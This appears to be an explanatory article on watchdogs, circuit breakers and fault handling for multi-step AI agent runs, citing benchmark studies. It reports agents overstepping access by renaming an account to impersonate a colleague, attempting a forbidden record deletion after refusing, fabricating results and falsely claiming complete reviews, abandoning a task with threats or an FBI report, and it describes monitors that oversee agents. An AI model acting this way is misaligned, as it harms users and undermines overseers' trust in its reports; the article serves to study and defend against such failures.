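# Fault tolerance and watchdogs for AI agents: detecting and halting multi-step runs that go wrong

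## What is a watchdog, and what changes when it watches an AI agent?

In computing, a watchdog is a device or program that monitors another program and intervenes, usually by restarting it, when that program stops working properly. It is one of the older tools of fault tolerance, the branch of engineering that tries to keep a system working correctly when part of it fails. Developers now apply the same idea to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by calling software tools and reading the results. The idea doesn't transfer perfectly, because a classic watchdog intervenes when a program stops sending signals, but an agent that has gone badly wrong may remain as active as before.

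### One run, step by step

Suppose a user in New York asks an agent to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon that opens on 12 March. The agent has one tool that finds and books flights, one that books hotel rooms, and one that charges the user's card. The model at the agent's core only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds the text it reads (its context), carries out the tool calls, and enforces limits on time and money.

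The harness gives the model the user's request and a description of each tool. The model writes a tool call, a structured request such as a flight search with two cities and a date. The harness sends the call to the airline's service and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the context and writes its next call. Each cycle is a step, and a run is one attempt at the task, from the first step to the last.

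*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes the cycle as repeating until the task completes or the run hits a limit. In many systems, the model's own output determines when the task counts as complete. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), which surveyed how seventeen agent frameworks choose between continuing and stopping, quotes the documentation of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agent toolkits. Both toolkits end the run once the model produces output that contains no tool calls, and this rule does not include a check that the user has a room in Lisbon.

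### Fault, error and failure

Now suppose the flight tool has a bug that makes it report the departure date as the arrival date for overnight flights. The agent picks a transatlantic flight that leaves on the evening of 11 March and lands the next morning. Because the tool reports an arrival on 11 March, the agent books a hotel room from that night, and the user pays for a night they spend on the plane.

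*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for this chain. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, here the booking for the wrong night. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, here the false arrival date in the agent's context. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of the error, here the bug. The fault is dormant as long as users ask only for daytime flights, and the first overnight flight makes it active. Many errors never cause a failure. If the agent had read the airline's confirmation and corrected the date before it booked the hotel, the user would have noticed nothing.

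Whether an event is a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The wrong date is a failure of the flight service and a fault for the agent that relies on it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) studies agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface standard, and calls this an external fault from the agent's side. Avižienis and colleagues add that an external fault does harm only if the system has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets it through. The Lisbon agent's vulnerability is a harness that never checks whether a flight lands after it takes off. The agent's builder cannot repair the airline's software but can add that check.

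Whether an agent has failed depends on the user's whole request, which covers more than the end result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's specification as S = (G, I, A, B), where G is the required outcome, I the conditions that must hold, A the set of actions the agent may take and B its budget. A run completes the task if G holds in the final state. It completes the task within policy only if G holds, every action is in A, and the conditions in I hold wherever they apply. An agent that books the flight and room by editing the user's employee record has met G but failed the task as specified.

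Wang and colleagues also count safe termination, in which the agent abstains or hands over to a person, as an acceptable outcome where the specification allows it. Stopping can keep a run safe but also prevent it from finishing. A compromise is what Avižienis and colleagues call a degraded mode, in which the system still offers part of its service. If the hotel tool is down, the agent can book the flight and tell the user that the room still needs booking.

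### The watchdog timer

The original watchdog is a hardware counter that counts down from a preset time, such as 250 milliseconds. While the program works, it regularly writes to the counter to restart the countdown, which engineers call kicking the watchdog. If the program hangs, the counter reaches zero and the circuit resets the processor, which starts the program afresh. The watchdog checks only whether a kick arrived in time, so it needs no information about what the program is for.

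That test is easy to defeat by accident. *top two mistakes with watchdog timers* (2010), a post for engineers, ranks having no watchdog at all as the worst mistake, followed by having a second hardware timer trigger the kick, for instance every 200 milliseconds. That timer fires whether or not the main program has hung, so the kicks prove only that the timer is running.

A watchdog must also be independent of what it watches. *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* (Ganssle, 2011) describes the failure of Clementine, a space probe that had mapped the Moon and was due to visit an asteroid. On 7 May 1994 its processor apparently hung and, while hung, opened one or more thrusters. The designers had written a timeout for runaway thrusters, but it was software on the same processor, so it hung too. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect. By the time a hardware reset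 worked, the probe was spinning at 80 revolutions per minute and had almost no fuel. The processor had a built-in watchdog, but the project had chosen not to use it, over the objections of the lead software designer. The software team later said that a simple watchdog might not have caught this failure.

Ganssle distrusts simple watchdogs because a crashed program seldom just stops. More often it jumps to a random place in its code and keeps executing, and it may keep kicking the watchdog. This problem is directly relevant to agents. One remedy is a "window" watchdog, which resets the system if kicks come too slowly or too fast. Another is to make the program check its progress before each kick. In Ganssle's scheme, the program sets a variable at the start of its main loop, adds a fixed amount at each of two checkpoints, and kicks only if the total is right. A kick is then evidence that the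 program passed both checkpoints in order.

A reset does not fix a permanent fault. A machine with broken hardware will keep hanging and resetting, so Murphy and Barr (2001), in *Watchdog Timers*, advise counting the resets and giving up after a fixed number.

### Heartbeats, and why a looping agent passes

Between separate processes or machines, a heartbeat serves the same purpose as the kick. A process regularly sends this small message to show that it is still running, and an observer raises an alarm when the messages stop. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed specification for agents, recommends sending the heartbeat from the agent's main work loop rather than an independent thread, which guards against the timer mistake described above. It also recommends a counter that the agent increments whenever it makes progress, and it allows a short code that identifies the reason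 for a long wait, such as a model call or a tool call.

The simplest agent watchdogs track elapsed time. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a long-running system in which a separate scheduler checks how long ago the last session was active and reboots any session that has stalled past its normal period. This catches an agent whose process has died or whose model call never returned.

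A heartbeat watchdog does not catch a loop. Suppose the Lisbon agent searches for a room under 80 dollars, finds none, and repeats the search with the same filter. On each pass, the model writes a well-formed call, the tool responds, the main loop advances, and the heartbeat goes out on time. A window watchdog doesn't detect the problem either, because the heartbeats are regular. A progress counter helps only if the rule for incrementing it is a good one. If the agent adds one for every completed tool call, the counter climbs for as long as the loop lasts. Engineers use the term livelock for a system that keeps acting without making progress.

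Wang and colleagues describe a run from a published test in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and each of those turns would have produced a heartbeat on time. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied.

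### The circuit breaker

A watchdog monitors a program, while a circuit breaker sits between that program and something it depends on, and cuts the connection when the dependency keeps failing. Michael Nygard popularised the circuit breaker pattern, and Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) is the usual short account of it. When a remote service hangs, callers pile up waiting for it and can run out of resources and fail too. To prevent this, the breaker wraps the call and is always in one of three states.

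| State | What happens to a call | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | The breaker passes it on and counts failures | The count reaches a threshold, and the breaker opens |
| Open | The breaker returns an error at once, without contacting the service | A waiting period runs out, and the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | The breaker lets a trial call through | Success closes the breaker; failure opens it again and restarts the wait |

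The breaker in Fowler's sample code trips after five failures, and a successful call resets the count. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, the breaker counts only failures within a given time period. A more refined breaker can trip at a certain failure rate (Fowler mentions 50% as a possibility) or have different thresholds for different errors, perhaps ten for timeouts and three for refused connections.

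During an outage, a breaker on the hotel tool would stop the Lisbon agent's repeated failing calls and spare the hotel's server the extra load. The agent still has to handle the resulting error sensibly. Fowler makes the same point about ordinary software, where a program might queue a card payment for later or show slightly stale data. A breaker also can't detect a wrong answer that is returned without an error. The flight tool with the date bug never times out or returns an error code, so its breaker stays closed.

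### What agents change

Wang and colleagues single out three classical problems, including retries, that take a new form when the program is an agent. Suppose the card tool charges the user but the confirmation is lost. Conventional software sends the identical request again with an idempotence key, a label that lets the payment service recognise the repeat and avoid charging twice. An agent's model writes the request again, and may word the description differently or round the amount. A key computed from the original request may then not match the new one, in which case the service processes the retry as a new purchase and charges the user again.

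A second difference is that much of an agent's state is semantic, so its correctness depends on its meaning. A conventional system can use a checksum to verify that stored data has not changed since it was written. The note "arrives 11 March" would pass that check because it has not changed, but it is false, and detecting the error requires comparing the note with the airline's record.

The last difference concerns effects outside the system. A checkpoint, a saved state from which a run can restart, covers the agent's own memory and perhaps its files, but not the hotel's reservation system. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that distributed transactions have always had this problem, so it is the least novel of the three. It is worse for agents because their frameworks often keep no record of which outside actions the agent has already taken.

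Together these undermine the reset, the remedy a hardware watchdog relies on. A reset works when the program's code is sound and its starting state is known. If the Lisbon agent restarts from a checkpoint taken after the flight search, the false date is restored with everything else. If it restarts from the user's original request, it may book a second room, because nothing in its new context mentions the first. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (preprint, July 2026) considers another idea from safety engineering, the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller can override a more capable, unverified one. It concludes that how to adapt such ideas to language-based controllers remains an open question.

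Fault tolerance for an agent therefore involves four tasks, and a watchdog in the strict sense covers only the second and third. First, the harness has to contain bad input, so that an impossible arrival date never enters the context as fact. Second, the watchdog, which sits outside the agent, has to detect that a run is failing even while the agent keeps taking steps. The evidence it needs is often available, since Wang and colleagues found evidence against the error in most of the failed runs they examined. Third, the watchdog has to stop the run in a way that a malfunctioning agent cannot block and that does not leave a payment half made. Finally, a person or program has to recover from the failure by finding out what the agent actually booked, cancelling the night that nobody will use, and deciding whether the run can continue from there.

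## How do multi-step runs go wrong?

Some runs fail because a service is down or a program crashes, and ordinary error handling catches most of these failures. Failures are harder to catch when they start with a step that looks normal, such as an unchecked assumption, and get worse as later steps build on it. The run with the renamed chat account contains several of the common patterns.

### The renamed account

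*TheAgentCompany* (2024) is a benchmark that gives agents office tasks, with a chat server, shared files and simulated colleagues. In one run, an agent renamed its own account to "Alex Turner", messaged the wrong colleague and waited for 81 turns. It could change the name because it was logged in to the chat as an administrator and could open the user management page. *TheAgentCompany* gives renaming a user as an example of the fake shortcuts that agents sometimes create to skip the hard part of a task when the next step is unclear.

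Of the 98 agent actions in the log, Wang and colleagues count only two that changed anything outside the agent: the renaming and the misdirected message. Two observations in the log showed evidence of the mistake, but no check caught it. The account kept its new name after the run ended. A watchdog that stopped the run at the tenth report of waiting would have saved about 70 turns, but both changes had already happened by then.

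### Repeated calls and livelock

In the simplest kind of loop, an agent repeats the same call. The July 2026 study *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* tested seven models, mostly from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on calculating an average profit from a file. In one run, the agent had the correct average within the first few turns but kept rereading the file and recalculating the same number until it reached the ten-turn limit. The study's term for this is "operational hallucination", meaning that the agent's actions fit the text it has generated but not the actual state of the task.

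In the study, three identical tool calls in a row count as livelock. Only Llama 3.1 went into livelock on the harmless averaging task. GPT-4o did so on all three tasks that it should have refused, such as deleting a patient's record for fun. The study used only four tasks, and most of the reported rates come from a single run per model, so the results show that livelock happens but are little evidence of how common it is.

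An agent can get stuck in a loop without repeating identical tool calls. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models from 2024 and early 2025 run a simulated vending machine business for up to 2,000 messages per run. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini stopped issuing tool calls in the required format and instead wrote that it would advance to the next day. It continued this way for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. No tools ran during that time, so a rule that counts identical tool calls would not have detected the loop.

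An agent can also get stuck in a loop of valid calls. When Backlund and Petersson removed the vending machine's daily fee, GPT-4o mini appeared to get stuck waiting day after day without working towards any sales. Each call succeeded and the simulated date moved forward, so a naive progress counter would have counted this as progress.

### Cascading errors

*Vending-Bench* also shows how a small error grows. When the agent orders stock, it receives a confirmation email with an expected arrival date. On that date, the agent starts work in the morning and assumes the goods have arrived, though they may come later in the day. It tells a second agent, which handles the physical machine, to fill the shelves. The second agent reports an error because the storeroom is empty. A person would wait for the delivery notice or check again in the afternoon. In the runs that failed, the agent took the error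 as a sign of a larger problem and tried to solve that.

The next steps varied by model. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer on average, searched for a support team that did not exist, declared the business closed, and then found that the simulation was still charging its daily fee of 2 dollars. It reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It sent the supplier daily threats of legal action, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses the term "meltdown" for this kind of change from coherent but wrong behaviour to looping, self-contradiction and invented tool outputs.

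Every model in Backlund and Petersson's test had runs that derailed. Full contexts don't seem to explain these failures, and they are a poor warning sign, at least for these models. The test capped each agent's context at 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), and the day the context filled up was only weakly correlated with the day sales stopped (0.167 across nine models). Under Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sales stopped on average 51 days after the context was full.

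Backlund and Petersson report that derailed runs rarely recover, but one Gemini 2.0 Flash run did. At message 245 the model wrote that the business had failed, and it did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Around message 1,081 it inferred from the date on an old email that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock the machine, and it went on to make some sales. Most watchdogs would have ended the run long before then, which would usually have been the right decision because recovery is rare.

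### Drift

In a drifting run, the agent gradually strays from its task or past a limit on what it may do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet strayed from its task in another *Vending-Bench* run. It had not understood how to stock the machine, blamed its poor sales on a bad location, and began researching permits for a new site.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* calls the second kind of failure safety drift. An agent that was asked to delete a patient's record for fun replied that this would be unethical and illegal. On later turns it read the patient database several times and finally tried to run code that would remove the record. The refusal was only text in the context, and nothing in the harness treated it as a decision that ended the task.

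Four of the seven models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) refused this task in words and then failed the study's test of their actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 passed both tests. The action test is strict, since it counts any tool call on a forbidden task as a failure, even one that only reads a file. It also gives one score for the whole run, so the results can show a mismatch between words and actions but not whether it developed gradually. The step-by-step log of the deletion attempt is better evidence of drift than the scores.

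### Fabricated results

Sometimes the agent supplies a result that no tool returned. Wang and colleagues found runs in which an agent passed a tool the placeholder text "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" instead of a real access key, and the tool still reported success. In another run, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that their distances were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified.

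A closely related error is to carry on as though a failed action had worked. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests for this by placing an agent at a point where its last action had no effect. A second language model then grades the next step, giving two points if the agent acknowledges the problem and adapts, one if it adapts without mentioning it, and none if it continues as if the action had succeeded.

Agents also misreport what they have checked. Smyth and colleagues (2026), in a preprint that Wang and colleagues summarise, found that in 68% of runs, frontier coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review. In 80% of those runs, or over half of all runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

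### Silent aborts

An agent can also stop before the work is done and produce no error. In *TheAgentCompany*, an agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next. The colleague suggested Chen Xinyi, but the agent treated the task as finished without contacting her.

Newer models still make this kind of mistake. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to rename the measurements that a payment system records. Alarm rules read those measurements by name. DeepSeek V4 Pro made the change and reported that all 30 tests had passed, but it never opened the alarm rules, which still referred to the old names. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same task, opened the rules before renaming anything and updated all three alarms. The DeepSeek run was active throughout, finished, and passed its tests, so a watchdog could detect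 the omission only if it had information that the alarms depended on the names.

### A crash that passes for an answer

The last pattern occurs in the harness. Wang and colleagues found it in logs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs several others and tracks their progress in a ledger. The model provider's content filter rejected one of the orchestrator's requests for a ledger update, which ended the run. The script running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

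A text search of the raw logs found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) in Who&When, a public collection of failed runs, and 25 of the 26 ended with such an answer. Because the search was mechanical, this is one of the most reliable counts in the study. Human annotators labeled the agent responsible for each failure in the collection. In 21 of those 25 runs, they blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, most often the one that browses the web. A harness that has to produce something after a crash can simply mark the output as a fallback, so that neither a user nor a watchdog mistakes it for a completed task.

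### Names for the symptoms

The best-known catalogue of such failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which has 14 failure modes in three categories. Cemri, Pan and colleagues built it for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) by closely analysing 150 runs of systems in which several agents work together. They then applied it to 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

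| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; step repetition; loss of conversation history; unawareness of stopping conditions |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset; failure to ask for clarification; task derailment; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; mismatch between reasoning and action |
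| Task verification | Premature termination; no or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

Step repetition accounts for 15.7% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded, and unawareness of stopping conditions for 12.4%. Limits on steps and repeated calls target these two modes, which together make up 28% of the total. Premature termination, which includes the silent abort, accounts for 6.2%. The proportions depend on how a system is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy for teams whose agents each keep a private context, has no category equivalent to step repetition.

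A failure label describes a symptom that successful runs can also show. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and found that incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a wrong result, separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other mode. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%, so a watchdog that stopped every run with this error would have stopped half of that model's successful runs.

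The same label can also cover different faults. Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 runs and traced it to five kinds of cause. In some runs, the verifier approved an invented fact. In others, it correctly checked an answer to the wrong question, because an earlier agent had garbled the task when passing it on.

### Where the fault enters and when it shows

In a study published in November 2026, Wang and colleagues traced the failures in 95 runs of six multi-agent systems back to their origins. Most of the runs came from Who&When and a few from the collection behind MAST. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure, the step at which the failure became visible, and any evidence during the run that contradicted the error.

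One instance of Claude annotated each run, reading it from start to finish and filling in a form with 38 fields. The paper reports no measure of agreement with human annotators, but the Who&When labels allow a partial check because they mark the step that people judged to be the decisive mistake. The step Claude marked as the origin was within one step of the human mark in 59% of the 88 runs compared. It was earlier than the human mark in 37 runs and later in 11. The systems are also older, from collections released in 2025, so the exact shares may not hold for current agents.

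In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run later. Across all 95 runs, the most common origin was a wrong decision made with adequate information (42%), followed by fabrication (26%) and misread or dropped observations (11%).

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 32 of these the evidence was already there when the fault entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged. These 60 runs make up 88% of the runs that had evidence.

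In 29 runs (31%), an agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error and none removed all of it. Magentic-One's orchestrator, for example, often detected a loop and wrote a new plan, but the plan kept the false assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in a different form.

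The zero is weaker evidence against the agents than it seems, because the sample contains only failed runs. A run in which an agent found and removed the error would probably have succeeded and been left out. Excluding successful runs also inflates the share of evidence that went unused, and it leaves unknown how often successful runs contain contradictory evidence. A developer would need to know that before letting a watchdog stop runs because of such evidence.

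The evidence on timing is stronger, because it comes from a larger study with newer models and human-reviewed labels. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of coding agents that used seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, then two people reviewed each run and settled every label. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, and half had reached the point after which they never recovered by about step 12, but only by about step 16 had half shown an observable sign of failure.

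By these figures, a watchdog that waits for an observable sign will seldom act in time to save the task, though it can still save money and prevent further damage. The two studies seem to disagree about how early a watchdog could act, since Wang and colleagues often found evidence well before the failure, but they probably count different things. Zhao and colleagues mark the first observable sign of the error, such as a check that exposes it. Wang and colleagues also count a line in a tool's output that contradicts the agent's belief, even if no agent ever mentions it. A watchdog can find such a line only by comparing the output with what the agent has claimed.

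Wang and colleagues' annotator also judged which safeguards could have caught each failure. The annotator estimated that a rule that detects stalled runs could have caught 40% of the failures, and that an independent judge that reads the unused evidence could have caught 74%. Nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place to test these estimates, and they do not count the healthy runs that either safeguard would have interrupted.

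## What should an agent do with a malformed input or tool result?

How an agent should handle a bad result depends on what is wrong with it. For example, when the Lisbon agent asks the hotel tool for the price of a room, the reply can be bad in four ways.

| Kind of bad result | Example from the hotel tool | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable data | The reply breaks off in the middle of a record | A parser |
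| Data that breaks its schema | The price field holds the word "ask" instead of a number | A schema validator |
| Well-formed but wrong data | The reply gives 80 dollars for a room that costs 180 | A comparison with other information |
| Late or missing data | No reply comes within 30 seconds | A timer |

A parser turns text into structured data, so it catches only text it can't parse. A validator checks a reply against a schema, which lists the required fields and the type of each. A reply with the wrong price can pass both checks if its format is correct. A timer can detect that no reply has come, but not whether the tool did what the agent asked.

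Users can also supply ambiguous data. The date 03/12 fits its schema but means 12 March to most Americans and 3 December to most Europeans, so the agent has to ask which one the user meant. A tool's reply can be correct but incomplete. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, traced many failures to services that were running but returned only part of their data, for instance because of limits on fields or pagination. An agent that reads only the first page of Lisbon hotels may wrongly conclude that none has a room under 80 dollars.

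*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* roughly estimates how common each kind is, using GPT-4o to classify 57,240 discussion threads from the public code repositories of 1,774 tool servers. Of the 13,824 failures it used, 71% were explicit error messages, 15% were well-formed but wrong outputs, 10% were late or missing replies, and 4% were outputs that broke their type or schema. A schema validator would have caught only about a fifth of the bad outputs that came without an error message. These are shares of reported problems, not of tool calls. People notice error messages more easily than wrong values, so the true share of silent errors may be higher.

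Safe degradation is an ordered set of responses to a malformed result, in which later ones leave more of the task undone. The harness checks the result, reports the error to the model, retries, tries another source, delivers a partial result, and finally stops or hands over to a person.

### Checking the result

The harness should parse and validate each result before adding it to the context. It can also check whether the values are plausible. For example, checking that a flight lands after it takes off would have caught the Lisbon agent's false arrival date.

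Checks that are too strict also do harm. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 1,106 tasks that had injected tool faults but could still be solved. When the fault changed only the form of a result, for example by adding a unit to a number, the models solved 58% of the tasks on average, their highest rate among the five fault types. A validator that rejected every unexpected format would have blocked answers that the models could often work out. A better rule is to reject a reply only when a field that the task needs is missing or unusable.

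### Naming the fault

If a check fails, the harness should give the model a typed error, which is a short structured message stating what kind of fault occurred, whether a retry might help, and whether the action may already have taken effect. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) notes that a tool call can fail because the agent sent a wrong argument, because the service is down, or because the service sent a malformed reply that the agent's side did not validate. Correcting the argument fixes only the first of these faults, and waiting helps only if the service will come back.

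Tian and colleagues provide the best evidence that this information matters. On 200 of their tasks, they gave five models another chance after each failure, either with a brief explanation of what was wrong with the tools or with ten more rounds and no explanation. The explanation raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, and the extra rounds raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5. GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, reached 84% with the explanation and 52% with the extra rounds. Tian and colleagues could always name the faults correctly because they had injected them. A real harness can name only the faults it detects, so its typed errors will help less.

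A harness can also mislabel a valid answer as a fault. "No rooms under 80 dollars" is a normal result, and retrying the search won't change it. Under the grading rubric in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), a tool is working correctly if it reports no results or rejects malformed input with an error. Treating a fault as a valid answer is more dangerous. If the hotel search crashes and the harness passes on an empty list, the agent will wrongly conclude that Lisbon has no rooms available.

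### Retrying within a budget

Retries suit transient faults, which disappear without repair. A common scheme allows four attempts and waits about 1, 2 and 4 seconds between them. The growing delays give an overloaded service time to recover. The harness also randomises each delay so that many clients that failed at the same moment don't all retry at once.

Retrying can't fix a permanent fault. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classes web error codes such as 503 (service unavailable) and 429 (too many requests) as transient, and codes such as 404 (not found) and 403 (forbidden) as permanent. A harness can use this distinction to decide whether to retry. Without such a rule, models tend to retry anyway. In Tian and colleagues' tests, models responded to a first failed call by calling the same tool again in 44% to 76% of runs, depending on the model. Models that retried more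 were not reliably more accurate.

Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry failed calls. Suppose the model calls the hotel tool up to 4 times, the harness sends each of those calls up to 4 times, and the tool's server contacts the hotel's booking service up to 4 times per request. If the booking service is down, it receives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls for a single room search. In general, *k* layers that each make *n* attempts can send *n*<sup>*k*</sup> calls.

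This effect almost disappears when the fault is mild. If each call fails independently half the time, the same three layers send about 2 calls on average, because the lowest layer usually succeeds before the others need to retry. The booking service receives all 64 calls only when every call fails, and the extra load may then slow its recovery.

The simplest remedy is to let only one layer retry, usually the one closest to the fault. That layer marks its final error as non-retryable so that the layers above don't retry, which reduces the 64 calls to 4. A retry budget also limits retries across all requests, for example to one for every ten original calls. During a complete outage, the service then receives 10% more traffic than usual instead of several times as much. The harness should also limit the model's own repeated calls, since the model may call the tool again however the layers below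 are configured.

Retrying is most dangerous when the tool changes something and its reply never arrives. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of a payment whose outcome is unknown. The agent may take the payment twice if it retries, complete an unpaid order if it assumes the payment worked, or return money it never took if it issues a refund. It first has to find out what happened, by asking the payment service for the status or repeating the request with the same idempotency key. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), a preprint on such safeguards, reports that replaying an action after a crash duplicated its effect in 117 of 200 cases in simpler set-ups and in none with the full set of safeguards.

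A harness often can't tell from a tool's description whether a retry is safe. MCP lets a server mark a tool as safe to repeat, but the protocol doesn't enforce this hint, and its standard annotations have no field for an idempotence key or a status check. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public MCP servers and found that 26% had none of the four standard hints. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every hint for all of them. Without those tools, the share with no hints rises to 47%. A cautious harness therefore treats any tool that changes outside data as unsafe to retry unless the builder has established that it is safe.

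### Using another source, delivering part, or handing over

If retries fail, the agent can switch to another tool that does the same job. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, when a direct substitute was available, agents recovered from permanent, clearly reported faults in 45% to 69% of cases, depending on the model.

A second source does not help if it has the same fault, as when two travel sites read the same faulty airline feed. The agent also should not book a room through a second site while it does not know whether the first booking went through, because the user could end up with two rooms.

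An agent may substitute the model's own memory for a tool result without the user knowing. In one run in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, an agent computed unit conversions from memory instead of using its conversion tool. The LLM judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. Memory may be good enough for fixed conversions such as miles to kilometres, but it can't supply current information such as today's room price.

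The next option is to return a partial result, clearly marked as partial. The harness should label the result using its own record of which calls succeeded, since agents sometimes report work they haven't done. A partial result is the wrong choice when the parts are useful only together. For example, a non-refundable flight to Lisbon may be worth little to a user who can't find a room there.

If no part of the input or tool result is usable, the agent should abstain or hand the task to a person. The handover should list what the agent has done, which outcomes are unknown, and what the person needs to decide. Handing over at the first timeout would waste the person's time, because a second attempt may well succeed.

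### Errors that look like success

This procedure begins only after something has detected a fault. Zhu and colleagues measured what happens when the model must detect the fault itself. They built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and ran nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each test, they made a chosen tool either report an error or return corrupted data in a valid format, either temporarily or permanently.

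When the prompt warned of tool failures, the models recovered from 81% of transient errors that the tool reported, but from only about 28% of those where it silently returned corrupted data. Calling the tool again would have fixed either fault. Across transient and permanent faults together, the recovery rate was 37 percentage points lower for silent errors than for reported ones.

These silent errors were also easy ones, because Zhu and colleagues generated them under instructions that each be detectable by common sense, without outside information. Some were as plain as a negative price or a confirmed booking without a booking number. The hotel tool's wrong but believable price would probably be harder to catch.

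A warning in the prompt helps some models much more than others. On transient silent errors, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 7% to 43% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 6% to 28%. Both were still far below the 71% and 77% they achieved without faults. The warning is easy to add, but the harness still needs its own plausibility rules.

Tian and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. The models they tested solved 33% of tasks with timeouts and other execution failures, which often produce a visible error, compared with 58% of tasks where the output's format had changed. This is probably because a reply in a changed format still contains the right value, so the agent only has to extract it. In Zhu and colleagues' silent faults, the corruption replaced the value. The comparison is also imperfect because Tian and colleagues assigned each fault type only to tasks that suited it.

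A tool can also falsely report that it has changed something. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) notes that common benchmarks treat a tool's response as a faithful account of its effect, so they don't test for this. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does, as one of four types of injected fault. In one example, an airline tool reported a successful flight change but left the reservation unchanged. Reading the reservation back exposes the error, but an agent may do that too late. Across the four fault types, there were 44 runs in which the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it at some point. In 27 of them, the agent saw that evidence only after first using the false information. The harness can avoid this delay by reading the record back before the agent acts on the reported change.

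Trofimov and Novikov, who tested no agents, give an example of a problem that checking each result would miss. An agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed and both replies are accurate, but the total exceeds the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and can't get a refund for the flight. Only a rule about the whole trip could have prevented this.

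### Do larger models cope better with faults?

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* claims in its title that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance". The preprint introduces MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and disturbs some of the calls. It has six types of fault:

- small character errors
- substituted words
- values of the wrong type
- explicit error messages
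- delayed replies
- replies that never come

MCP-Injector draws these faults in the proportions found in the repository threads, so 91% of them are permanent.

The experiment used two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Each model ran 25 tasks in three agent frameworks, three times under each of three conditions, for 1,350 runs. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Part of this loss was probably unavoidable, since an agent can't always work around a tool that stays broken.

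The study found no clear difference between the larger and smaller models in how much of their fault-free score they kept. The estimated difference was about 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from 39 points worse to 37 points better for the larger model. Agents kept about 40% of their fault-free score on average, so the study could have missed a large advantage for either model.

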